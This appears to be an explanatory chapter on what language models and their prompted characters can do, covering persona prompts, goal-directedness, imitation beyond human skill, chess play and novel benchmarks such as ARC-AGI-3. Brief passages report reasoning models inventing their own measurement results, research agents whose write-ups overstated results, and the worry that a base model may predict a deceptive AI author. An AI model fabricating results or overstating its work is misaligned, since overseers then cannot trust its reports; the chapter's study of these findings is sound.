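Small models may respond to characters differently from large ones. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, several of them released that year, in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist, and made a matching version of each without the role. Both versions included the same strict instructions, such as to write exactly eight sentences or end with a particular phrase. A language model played the user for the rest of the conversation.

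The table gives the effect of adding the role for five of the models, in percentage points of each scale:

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Obeying strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

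One user asked for Python code to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model outlined a generic prediction program. When the request added "as a data scientist", the model accounted for how few patients develop sepsis, proposed a way to show doctors why the program had flagged someone, and warned that the usual fluids for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The answer's score for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

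These changes go beyond tone. If the warning about fluids is correct, it makes the answer better, and the model could evidently have given it without the role. The role seems to have changed what the model treated as part of the task. The average gains in depth and procedure remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, and three human raters largely agreed with the automatic judge on these two measures. But the requests came from people who had chosen to assign a role, so a role may have been especially likely to help with them.

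The effect on factual correctness is less certain. Scores rose with some judges and fell with others, so the study does not treat them as a general result.

Every model got worse at following strict instructions. A simple program checked this, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Length doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps a cardiologist's guideline has its own conventions, which crowd out arbitrary requests such as avoiding commas.

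Answers written in a role also tended to include more specifics that nothing in the conversation supported. For the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of the answers written in a role failed on this measure. About a third of the failures were statistics, and a quarter were named organizations and similar details. The overall increase was small, did not appear in GPT-5.4, and disappeared after adjustment for length, so the main cause seems to be that longer answers have more room for invention. Nobody checked the details, and some may have been true, but an invented statistic does more harm in an answer that already sounds like an expert's.

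### Ability that a model leaves unused

A model can also do poor work without playing a weak character, simply by not making full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call the extent to which a model applies its abilities to a given goal its *goal-directedness*. They measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

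A score of 1 means that the model used its full ability, even if it did the task badly, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than acting at random.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. A single reading of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging 16 readings cut that error to about a quarter of a centimetre.

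The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall the model's towers would be if it measured blocks just as accurately while building. Suppose, with invented figures, that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 16.8 cm and the model's real towers 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is its real gain over random towers divided by the simulated gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

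Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job, and the length of the conversation did not explain the decline. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height, it measured each of the five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not, and built a worse arrangement than it could have.

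In the tallest-tower task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its results were far below what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities.

All of these tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models that reason before acting, because these often made up the results of their own measurements. The method also assumes that a model's performance on a small task shows what it can do. If models perform below their ability on small tasks too, the true shortfall is larger.

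An expert prompt might reduce this kind of shortfall, because a character described as a careful surveyor would presumably measure more than once. But an instruction such as "Measure every block sixteen times and use the average" specifies the missing work directly. Basil and colleagues similarly advise organizations to focus on task-specific instructions and examples rather than on adding expert personas.

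### When an expert prompt is worth using

Unlike a base model, an assistant seldom needs an expert prompt to identify the task or to write better than the average author. An expert prompt is most likely to help with an open-ended request where the user wants a specialist's priorities as well as a correct answer, such as advice about symptoms or a plan that has to anticipate unusual complications. The role also makes statistics and references more likely to appear in the answer, so the user should check them. A plain request usually works better for a factual question or an answer that has to fit an exact format. If the prompt names an expert, that expert's field should cover the question.

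These are averages, and particular tasks can differ. Basil and colleagues found that a prompt could greatly help or harm a model's performance on an individual question while barely changing the model's overall accuracy. Someone who sends a model the same kind of request every day may therefore find an expert persona that helps. But they should test it on new requests, because the best of twenty useless prompts will still look good on the questions used to choose it.

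## Can a character outperform everyone the model learned from?

A base model learns by imitating people, but this doesn't have to limit the model, or its characters, to the level of the best of those people. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that human performance is not a ceiling for such models, and asks whether they might write more persuasively than any person or notice things in photographs that nobody else can see.

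### Predicting people and imitating them

The best-known argument against a human ceiling is that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" could pick the primes first and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring the product is so hard that much encryption relies on it.

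Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports how an experiment turned out, so predicting it perfectly would require knowing the outcome in advance. Even a mistake can be harder to predict than to make, because predicting it requires knowing how that particular person goes wrong. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement even after a model is as capable as the people who wrote the text.

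When AI safety researchers debated this argument in 2023, the main objection was that it describes a perfect predictor, and no real model is close to perfect. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move beforehand in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about codes, however hard perfect play may be. So the argument shows that nothing in the training objective stops a model at the human level, but it doesn't show that any given model will get past it.

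The same debate raised a question that bears more directly on characters, which is whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people, or does that thinking by predicting how people would reason. Suppose it has to say how a news story will end. It could predict the ending directly from patterns it learned in millions of other stories, or it could write a character who thinks the story through step by step and then gives a conclusion. If the character does better, then part of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human reasoning, which lead the model to right answers for the same reason they lead people to them.

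Both probably happen, and the mix depends on the task. A model that relies mostly on human steps could still outdo people by making fewer slips or by combining what different people know. It would have more trouble finding a kind of step that nobody has written down.

### Why a perfect imitation cannot beat the best player

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model achieves *transcendence* when it earns a higher average reward than the best of the people who produced its training data. They call these people experts, regardless of how well they perform.

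Suppose that k people answer every question equally often, and that person i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x). A model that imitates the group perfectly will give each answer with the average probability,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

Expected reward is the reward for each answer multiplied by its probability, added up over all the answers. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards:

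R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ).

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it. If three chess players find the right move 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, a perfect imitation of the group finds it 50% of the time. More training data would not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

The model can do better if the program that runs it lowers the temperature. Take five players who each choose the right move 40% of the time, in a position with seven plausible moves (all invented figures). In one version of the example, their errors scatter evenly, so each of the six wrong moves has a probability of 10%. In the other, the same tempting blunder attracts all five players half of the time, and the remaining 10% is spread over the other five moves. The model then plays the right move this often:

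| Temperature | Errors scattered | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the model plays the move most common among the five players it learned from. It outperforms all five when their mistakes differ, because the right move is still the most common, but it does worse than any of them when they share a blunder, because it then makes that blunder every time.

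The vote succeeds only when the right move is the model's first choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen with a single expert who knows the right answers but makes random mistakes. It can also happen when people know different things. Suppose each of five players knows the right move in a different fifth of all positions and otherwise picks at random from ten moves. Each player is right 28% of the time. But in any position, the right move has a probability of 28% averaged across the players, and each wrong move has 8%, so the vote is always right.

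### Chess models that beat their teachers

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on transcripts of games from Lichess, which Karvonen also used. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They didn't give the models the players' ratings. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish.

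At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The first had therefore surpassed its best teachers by nearly 500 points, a gap at which the stronger player normally takes more than 90% of the points. It did this only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. (Karvonen's skill vector needed games by strong players to work from, but a low temperature doesn't.)

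Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to compare the first model's moves at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have played at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. A weak player can play sensibly for a while and then ruin the game with one blunder. If other weak players would have blundered differently in the same position, or not at all, the vote removes the blunder.

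The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its training data was too uniform. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, using a score that is highest when every legal move is equally common and zero when everyone plays the same one. The moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 isn't just random slips.

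This explanation fits the theory, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from only three sets of games, and positions from the middle of a game seldom recur, so the measurement mostly covers openings and endgames. The measurement also counts all variety, including a choice between several good moves, but the vote depends on variety in the mistakes.

Lower temperatures also helped several ordinary language models answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. This suggests the method removes random errors from text as well as from chess, though it doesn't show that those models outperformed the people who wrote their training data. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of models finding solutions that a human expert could not find. A chess rating of 1500 is also far below the ratings of the best human players.

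A character written at a low temperature is therefore a bit like a majority vote on each word. It should do well when each step has one best continuation and people make different mistakes, and badly on popular misconceptions, such as the ones GPT-3 repeated until the prompt mentioned Professor Smith. When the answer is longer, a program can generate several complete versions and choose the most common conclusion, rather than voting on each word.

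### People who each know a little

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied two further ways an imitator can surpass its sources. They built an artificial world by keeping the structure of a real database of facts but replacing its people, places and things with invented ones, so that a model could not rely on facts from earlier training. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". After training on the paragraphs, a model had to complete sentences about what was true in this world.

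The first experiment repeated the vote. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. With 100 such experts, GPT-2 completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

People often hold the same false beliefs, and then the majority vote gives the wrong answer. But people also tend to write about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call the advantage this gives a model *skill selection*, because its answers in effect come mostly from the right specialist. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse (invented figures). On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both subjects, a perfect imitation also scores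 60%. But if the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text about cryptography, the imitation gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, in each subject. It therefore beats both of them on the test, even without lowering the temperature. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when everyone answers every question equally often.

In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. With enough experts, the model was nearly perfectly accurate as long as they mostly kept to their own subjects. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more about things they didn't know. But the experts' false beliefs seem to have been random and independent of one another, so voting may explain part of the accuracy.

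Skill selection is probably the main reason a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, which hardly anyone can do. This gives the model broader competence than any individual author, but on any single question it does no better than the specialist it is imitating.

The hardest case is a question that no expert can answer alone. One person might know that Orla was born in Vennick, and another that the mayor of Vennick is Tam. Neither knows that Tam is the mayor of Orla's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues call answering such a question *skill generalization*. They trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on the separate facts, along with up to 80,000 examples of two-step facts that lay within a single expert's knowledge. They then tested it on two-step facts that no single expert knew:

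| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing by simple shortcuts | 20% |
| Trained with all 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with the separate facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Allowed to write out the intermediate step | Over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all of the separate facts, so its low scores came from failing to combine them. It did much better when it could first write that Orla was born in Vennick and then complete a sentence about Vennick's mayor. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. A character who reasons in writing can therefore combine the knowledge of people who never met, even when the model has trouble combining it in a single step.

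These are small models in a simple, artificial world, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger models. The framework also leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, in which a model finds something beyond a combination of what its sources knew. Solving an open research problem might require this.

### Asking for a better result than usual

Some records give the result before the work that led to it. The record of a chess game may begin with a note that White won, and a business case study may open with the fact that the company survived before explaining how. A model trained on such records learns which actions tend to go with good results, so one way to prompt it for those actions is to state a good result first.

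*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built on this idea. It uses the same architecture as GPT, but learns from records of games and simulated robots instead of text. Each step in a record lists the points still to come in that run, the current situation and the action taken. To use the system, someone enters the score they want, which serves as a numerical version of an expert prompt. The model predicts an action, and the program carries it out, subtracts any points earned from the target and repeats the process.

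In the Key-to-Door task, an agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. When asked for a success, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 random runs and 94.6% after training on 10,000. A model that simply imitated the runs succeeded less than 2% of the time.

This is clearly transcendence by Zhang and colleagues' definition, since the only "expert" chose its moves at random. But about 30 in every 1,000 runs in the data were successful. A model that imitated only those runs did about as well (69.9% and 95.1%), so asking for success had much the same effect as discarding the failures.

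Recordings of bad play can still be useful when data is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models on a small sample of recorded play from the video game Breakout, and scored them on a scale where a professional gamer gets 100. Imitating the best tenth of the data gave a score of 28.5, and imitating all of it gave 138.9. The Decision Transformer averaged 267.5, though its results varied a lot between training runs. This model could learn how the game works from all of the recordings and still aim for a high score.

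Chen and colleagues also asked the Decision Transformer for higher scores than any in its training data. They report that it was "sometimes capable of extrapolation" and give the game Seaquest as their example. But its average score on Seaquest was only 2.5 on the same scale, so the extrapolation happened at a very low level of play.

The target score given to a model may matter more than the model's architecture. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a much simpler network that is also given a target score, and that matched the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

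### When asking for success finds luck

Asking for a good result has a basic weakness, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, explain with Bayes' rule. In any given situation, a model that has learned the data perfectly chooses each action with probability

P(action | score) = P(action) × P(score | action) / P(score).

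The model therefore favours actions that often lead to the requested score, but also actions that were common in the data. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but people choose it only 10% of the time. The usual action succeeds 10% of the time and people choose it 90% of the time. Runs where the good action succeeds make up 9% of the data (0.1 × 0.9), and so do runs where the usual action succeeds (0.9 × 0.1). So when the model is asked for a success, it picks each action half of the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts. That is better than the 18% success rate in the data, but always choosing the good action would have given 90%.

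A high target can even make the agent reckless. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a game with one action that always earns a point and two that are gambles. An agent asked for a high score will gamble, even if it learned from unlimited data, because every run with a very high score came from a gamble that paid off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that such a request favours actions with a chance of a very good outcome over actions with a good average outcome.

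The same thing could easily happen with characters. A prompt about an investor who turned $10,000 into a million within a year specifies a very high score. Most people who have done that took enormous risks, so the model may well write an investor who does the same. A chess record that begins by saying White won has a similar problem, because White sometimes wins when Black plays terribly. A model that writes both players' moves can match that result by making Black play badly.

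Asking for a high score also does not reliably make an agent combine the best parts of different attempts, which researchers call stitching. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a small example with two moves and no randomness. Both opening moves appear equally often in the data, each in a run that scored 1, although the best possible score is 2. When asked for 2, which never appears in the data, the agent relies on the runs that scored 1, and these give it no reason to prefer either opening. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that unlimited data does not solve this in general. Even when a very good run is possible, it may be too rare to learn from. In one of their examples, the number of recorded runs needed grows so quickly with the length of the task that 20 steps would require around ten billion.

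In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a fix. At every step, their system resets its target to the best result that anyone in the data achieved from the current situation, instead of keeping one target from the start. If one run began well and another ended well, and both passed through the same situation, the agent can start like the first and finish like the second, though both good parts must be in the data. The paper proves that the ideal version of this method never does worse than the ordinary one, and the method did better in their experiments.

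### Work too good for a human author

A prompt can ask for work that no person has ever done, but a model may not respond as intended. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that if nobody alive could plausibly produce the work, a model that simply predicts text should predict that the work won't appear, even if the model itself could write it.

Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a heading that promised a full solution to the problem of aligning AI, meaning making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model continued with a statement that there is no single solution, which was a sensible prediction because an article with that title probably would say so. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, a research organization, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution and began to describe it. They point out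 that this shows only that the model predicted an article that *claims* to solve the problem. The text might not have been the model's best attempt, and it certainly wasn't a solution. The ARC prompt made the depicted author appear more competent, but its effect on genuine competence was unknown.

The model may also treat the text as fiction. A book called *The Definitive Alignment Textbook*, with endorsements, could be a serious work from the future or an April Fools' joke from the present, and the joke is much more likely.

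Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model may attribute the work to an AI. They give the example of asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the players would almost certainly have been human, but by 2022 a strong enough game had to come from a computer. As AI systems improve, the same inference becomes reasonable for more kinds of work.

Even a small share of AI-written text can make an AI the likely author of a brilliant paper. As a made-up example, suppose AI systems write 1% of the papers in a field, and one in a thousand of their papers is brilliant, compared with one in a million of the papers by people. Out of every million papers, about ten are then brilliant papers by AI systems and about one is a brilliant paper by a person. A model continuing a brilliant paper should therefore assign a probability of about 91% to its author being an AI.

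GPT-3.5 seemed to make a similar inference about far less impressive writing. After writing a bland article on the future of AI, it added that the author was an AI writer. Hubinger and colleagues note that post-training may have made the model more likely to call itself an AI, so the example is only suggestive.

Predicting that an AI wrote a text can be harmless, and for a chess game it is the right guess. The danger is that the model might predict an AI that is trying to deceive its readers. Even a model that isn't superhuman could do this, as a person could. It would only need to have learned that such systems might exist and to write its best guess at what one would say. This applies most directly to base models. The Assistant is already an AI character, so for most users the risk depends on which sort of AI the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how well their account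 describes models trained with human feedback.

They discuss several ways to keep the predicted author human, such as removing AI-written text from the training data or describing a world in which AI progress has stalled. They think none of these can safely produce work beyond what a human society could achieve. One of their suggestions is to ask for less. A user could write increasingly ambitious prompts, check how good the resulting work is, and stop when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes the model more likely to predict an AI author but doesn't improve the work, because the model is already doing the best it can.

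## How well do written agents do on tasks that are new?

A task can be more or less new to a model. The most familiar tasks appear throughout the training text, even if nobody set out to teach them. Less familiar tasks include old tasks with a changed rule, skills invented after the text was written, and games designed to be as unlike anything else as possible. Research is hard to place on this scale, because the answer to an open question is new to everyone, but the model may have read thousands of papers about how to look for it. Performance doesn't fall steadily as tasks become less familiar.

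### Chess from a written record

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had some post-training in following instructions but continued text instead of chatting. Users soon discovered that it could play chess. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes a program that gives the model the written record of a game, headed with the names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and two very high ratings. The model then writes the next move. This is a scene prompt in which the characters are champions. As with the translator, the work is itself text. The model had no tools, so it had to work out where the pieces were from the list of moves.

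Carlini, a casual player, lost to it. It played well in positions that had never occurred online, and it made no illegal moves in its first few thousand. Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, tested it more systematically against weakened versions of Stockfish, along with two models post-trained for chat:

| Model | Format | Games | Games with an illegal move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
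| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Continues text | 439 | 16% | About 1750 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | About 1300 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | Too few legal games |

Acher puts a rating of 1750 in about the top 15% of players on Lichess. The 16% figure also makes GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct look worse than it was. In most of those games, the "illegal move" was the score "1-0", meaning that White had won. When the model wrote this, it was nearly always playing Black, and Stockfish usually rated Black's position as losing, so the model had in effect resigned. GPT-4's illegal moves were real mistakes, such as moving a piece to a square it could not reach.

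Acher concluded that training for chat had probably made the models worse at chess, but acknowledged that the models might also have been trained on different chess games. An older model that also continued text, text-davinci-003, made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, so continuing text was not enough by itself to play chess well.

A year later, the blogger Dynomight found a way to recover much of the missing skill. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarizes the two changes that helped most: including three examples of a position and a suitable reply, and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. With these changes, GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, so it had been able to play much better than it did when asked in the ordinary way.

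The format of the task can therefore hide an ability almost completely. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested over 50 models by having them choose actions during a conversation. Only the most powerful reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even though all of them could ask for a list of legal moves. Playing from a game record in 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had won 44 of its 45 legal games against a random opponent and drawn the other. (It wrote something illegal in another 16, most often promoting a pawn without naming the new piece.)

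The 2023 result may not be quite the unintended skill that people often describe. Willison quotes an OpenAI paper saying that the chess games in GPT-4's training text were all between players rated 1800 or higher, so somebody evidently chose them for their quality. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on the same games, which OpenAI has not confirmed, it played slightly worse than the weakest players in them.

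### Reaching the same position by a strange route

Carlini also tested how much the model's chess depended on familiar games. He took puzzles from real Lichess games and used a program to construct a second, implausible sequence of legal moves that led to the same position. Someone looking at the board would find the puzzle equally hard either way, but the model did only half as well after the implausible moves.

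Carlini suggested two explanations. The model might have taken the strange moves as a sign of weak players and played weakly to match, or it might have lost track of the pieces. Karvonen (2024) studied a small model trained only on chess in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, and the experiments with random openings described earlier support the first explanation for that model. Acher found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played 71 of 73 games without an illegal move after ten random opening moves, which suggests that it did not completely lose track of the pieces either. But choosing a good move takes a more accurate picture of the board than choosing a legal one, so the model may still have been partly confused about the position.

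The model also did not always play to win. When White moved its king out on the second move, a well-known joke, the model replied by moving out its own king. That is one of the worst moves available, but people tend to play it when they are sharing the joke.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Strange openings make the positions unfamiliar but don't change the rules of chess. Another approach is to change a rule and see whether the model adapts. In ordinary arithmetic, 47 + 35 is 82. In base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, it is 83. The procedure for adding and carrying is the same, so somebody who understands it should be able to do both, while somebody who has only memorized sums will write 82 in base 9 too.

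*Reasoning or Reciting* (2023) tested models on pairs of tasks, one with the usual rules and one with altered rules. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not the researchers asked them to reason step by step. But they usually did better than chance, so they hadn't simply memorized the usual answers.

A model might also fail because it doesn't understand the new rule, so the researchers checked its understanding separately. For base 9, a check could be to ask which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the altered tasks, which suggests that it understood the change but had trouble applying it.

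This is good evidence that 2023 models relied partly on familiar versions of a task. But people are also slower and less accurate in base 9, and the models had probably trained on a lot of arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use.

Reasoning before answering seems to have helped some later models with this problem, as it did Claude in the nested-sentence test described earlier. By 2026, agents could also handle some games that came out after their training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex agent loop, beat a randomized daily challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, but it is a sequel, and people had written about the original for years. One win also doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.

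### Programming for a model from 1930

A cleaner way to ensure that a skill is new to a model is to train the model only on text from before the skill existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. There were no digital computers then, so the training text should contain no computer programs.

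Levine and colleagues tested models trained on old text on short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few working Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of a model's 100 tries succeeded. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but they improved slowly with more training.

Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus.

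Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies an example with small random changes could also find the right change within 100 tries. Only the programming language was new, since people had been writing about ciphers and subtraction for centuries before 1931.

Even a cut-off date doesn't guarantee that a task is new. Modern text got into the collection through wrongly dated documents and later introductions to old books, so the model learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Some text about computers could have got in the same way. The comparison with web-trained models is also not entirely fair to the old text, because much of it was poorly scanned. In a separate experiment, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions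 of the same texts.

Further training greatly changed the result. *talkie-1930-coder*, by ricdomolm on Hugging Face, describes training the 1930 model on 100,000 records of agents working on software problems, then running it in an agent loop on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. It solved an average of 4.48% of them. A companion model that started from web text and had the same further training solved 5.75%. The 1930 model's score varied by more than a percentage point between runs, so the gap is only weak evidence of a difference between the models.

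This suggests that most of the little skill both models had came from the 100,000 records rather than from their earlier training text. After those records, programming was no longer new to the 1930 model. Both models also failed about 19 tasks in 20, so the test may have been too hard to show a larger difference between them.

### Games built to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3, the set of wordless games introduced at the start, is designed so that everything about a task is new except a few basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but it has to find out what these actions do in each game. It must experiment until something works, then use what it has learned on later levels that combine several rules.

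Agents don't get far by luck. *ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which a program pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure it could not complete any level after the introductory one. The scoring also compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

People can solve all of the games, and when the test launched in March 2026, no leading model scored even 1%. This changed within months:

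| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Under 1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

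The game's own program decides whether an agent has completed a level, so these scores don't depend on how capable the agent sounds. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a typical person shouldn't be expected to score 100%. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

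### What the setup contributes

The two setups present the same games and differ mainly in what the model can remember.

OpenAI looked into this after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July. The official program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the program also deleted the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, and could eventually lose the record of the experiments it had used to learn the rules.

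OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and had the record summarized, instead of cut off, when it grew too long. With these two changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The model had no new training and no new information about the games, so it must already have had much of the ability that the lower score seemed to rule out.

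According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a common setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison between models fair. That is a good reason to have one, but the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person who plays these games remembers her plan from one move to the next. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result separately.

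Memory can make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's scores show. In the standard setup, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. With reasoning set to "none", its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. The model should have had little private reasoning to keep in that case, so the gain probably came mostly from better handling of the long record.

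The model still had to write useful notes. In the standard setup, it invented a compact code for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. In a separate test that let it run programs, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats the results of that test as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers didn't have any.

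Some setups may give the model more than memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports that the company's software raised Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to nearly 100%. People who know what kind of game is coming can build some of that knowledge into a setup, and the agent's score then partly measures the builders' skill.

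### Research with no known answer

A game's designer knows its rules, but nobody knows the answer to an open research question. Agents' results here are much more mixed.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI had two models try to invent a method for training AI. People had recently found a good method that neither model had seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

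In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from work that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering needed to write and run the experiments, but the researchers who had done that work rejected both results.

If the only readers had been people who judged the write-ups by how professional they looked, both studies might have reported successes.

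This could not have happened with VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of it, both written by AI systems. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The statement concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are sums of many products, about 2.4 quintillion for a 20-by-20 grid. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps at that size. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication. As the grid grows, the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent must eventually exceed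 any fixed power of the grid's width.

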